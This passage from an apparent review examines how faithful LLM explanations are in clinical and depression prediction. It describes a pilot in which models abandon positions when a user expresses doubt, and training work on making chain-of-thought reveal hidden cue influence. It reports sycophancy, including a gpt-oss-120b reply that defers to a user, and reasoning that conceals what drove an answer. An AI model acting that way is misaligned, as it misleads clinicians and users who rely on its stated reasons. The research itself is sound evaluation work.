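One prompt told the models to identify the key evidence before editing it. The resulting edits overlapped more with evidence people had marked but reversed the models' labels less often. Adjusting a prompt until a depression classifier cites the same evidence as clinicians could therefore make its explanations less faithful.

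### Expressions of doubt

A clinician may question a model's explanation, and the reply can show how stable the model's position is. *A Pilot Study on Doubt Robustness of LLMs in Clinical Prediction Explanation* (2026) tested this on predictions of in-hospital death, using the MIMIC-III database of intensive-care records. LLMs explained a predicted risk and indicated whether they agreed with it, then received a follow-up that expressed doubt. Instruction-tuned models often reversed their position. Reasoning models were more stable, but their stability was still limited.

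The pilot also found that the LLMs relied heavily on the predictions they were given rather than on the patients' actual outcomes. An LLM that defends any prediction it receives, then abandons it when someone objects, is a poor guide to both the prediction and the outcome. But the test does not directly measure faithfulness, because agreeing with a doubtful user shows how the model responds to pressure, not what produced its original answer. A fair test would challenge correct and incorrect predictions equally, to see whether the model gives way more often when the prediction is wrong. It would also include a neutral follow-up, such as a request to repeat the explanation.

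### Tests on mental-health labels

No published study appears to have used any of these tests on an LLM's written reasons for a depression or suicide-risk label. The closest evidence comes from the exam question about the cheerleader. Bolegave and Bhattacharya note that few studies have a structured way to check even whether explanations agree with clinical reasoning, which is easier to measure than whether they match the model's behaviour.

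The test would be fairly easy to run. ReDSM5 is a reasonable starting point because a psychologist marked the evidence in each post by sentence, and the posts are long enough to provide uncited text for a control. An evaluator could take 100 posts for which a model cites three symptoms and prepare 15 versions of each: the original, seven with one or more of the cited symptoms removed, and seven with the same amount of uncited text removed instead. Running each version ten times would take 100 × 15 × 10 = 15,000 short queries. The evaluator would then report how much more often the label changes when cited symptoms are removed than when other text is. Clinicians would need to check the edited posts, which would probably cost more than the queries.

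### Training for faithful explanations

Developers can also use counterfactuals to train a model. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that allows another LLM, the simulator, to predict what the model would do in a different situation. With planted cues, the method works as follows:

1. The model answers a question with a cue, such as a user's opinion, and again without it.
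2. The simulator reads the question with the cue and the model's reasoning, then predicts the answer without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state whether the cue influenced the answer.
4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely.

The reward does not depend on the model ignoring the cue. In one example, gpt-oss-120b had to judge whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut, and the user had suggested that it wasn't. After training, the model reasoned that eating it was inconsiderate, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the user's answer. The reply was still sycophantic, but a reader could now see that the model had deferred to the user.

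On logic questions, the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator could detect from the reasoning rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. On general-knowledge questions, a measure that combines detection and false alarms improved by about 35 points for gpt-oss-120b. Raising the model's reasoning effort had little effect on that measure. For Qwen3-235B, training beat the best prompt by 25 points, even though one prompt described the test in detail. Accuracy usually fell by only one or two points.

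The improvement extended to cues and subjects absent from training. A smaller model trained on general-knowledge questions improved by 28 to 47 points on three other datasets, including MedQA, the source of the exam questions Bolla and colleagues used.

Gains were much smaller when the questions were altered by changing their content rather than by planting a cue. The simulator's accuracy rose by about two points, and on two of the four datasets this was because the model's answers became more predictable, not because its reasoning became more informative. Training on planted cues also did not carry over to these questions. The models seem to have learned to report the kind of influence they were trained to report, which is useful but far from a general ability to describe what drives their answers.

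The combined measure rose only from 53% to 57% for cues that counted against an answer, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues that favoured one. Text given to a depression classifier would often contain cues that count against an answer, because people write things like "I know I'm not depressed, just tired". If that sentence changed the label, even a model trained in this way might not mention it in its explanation.
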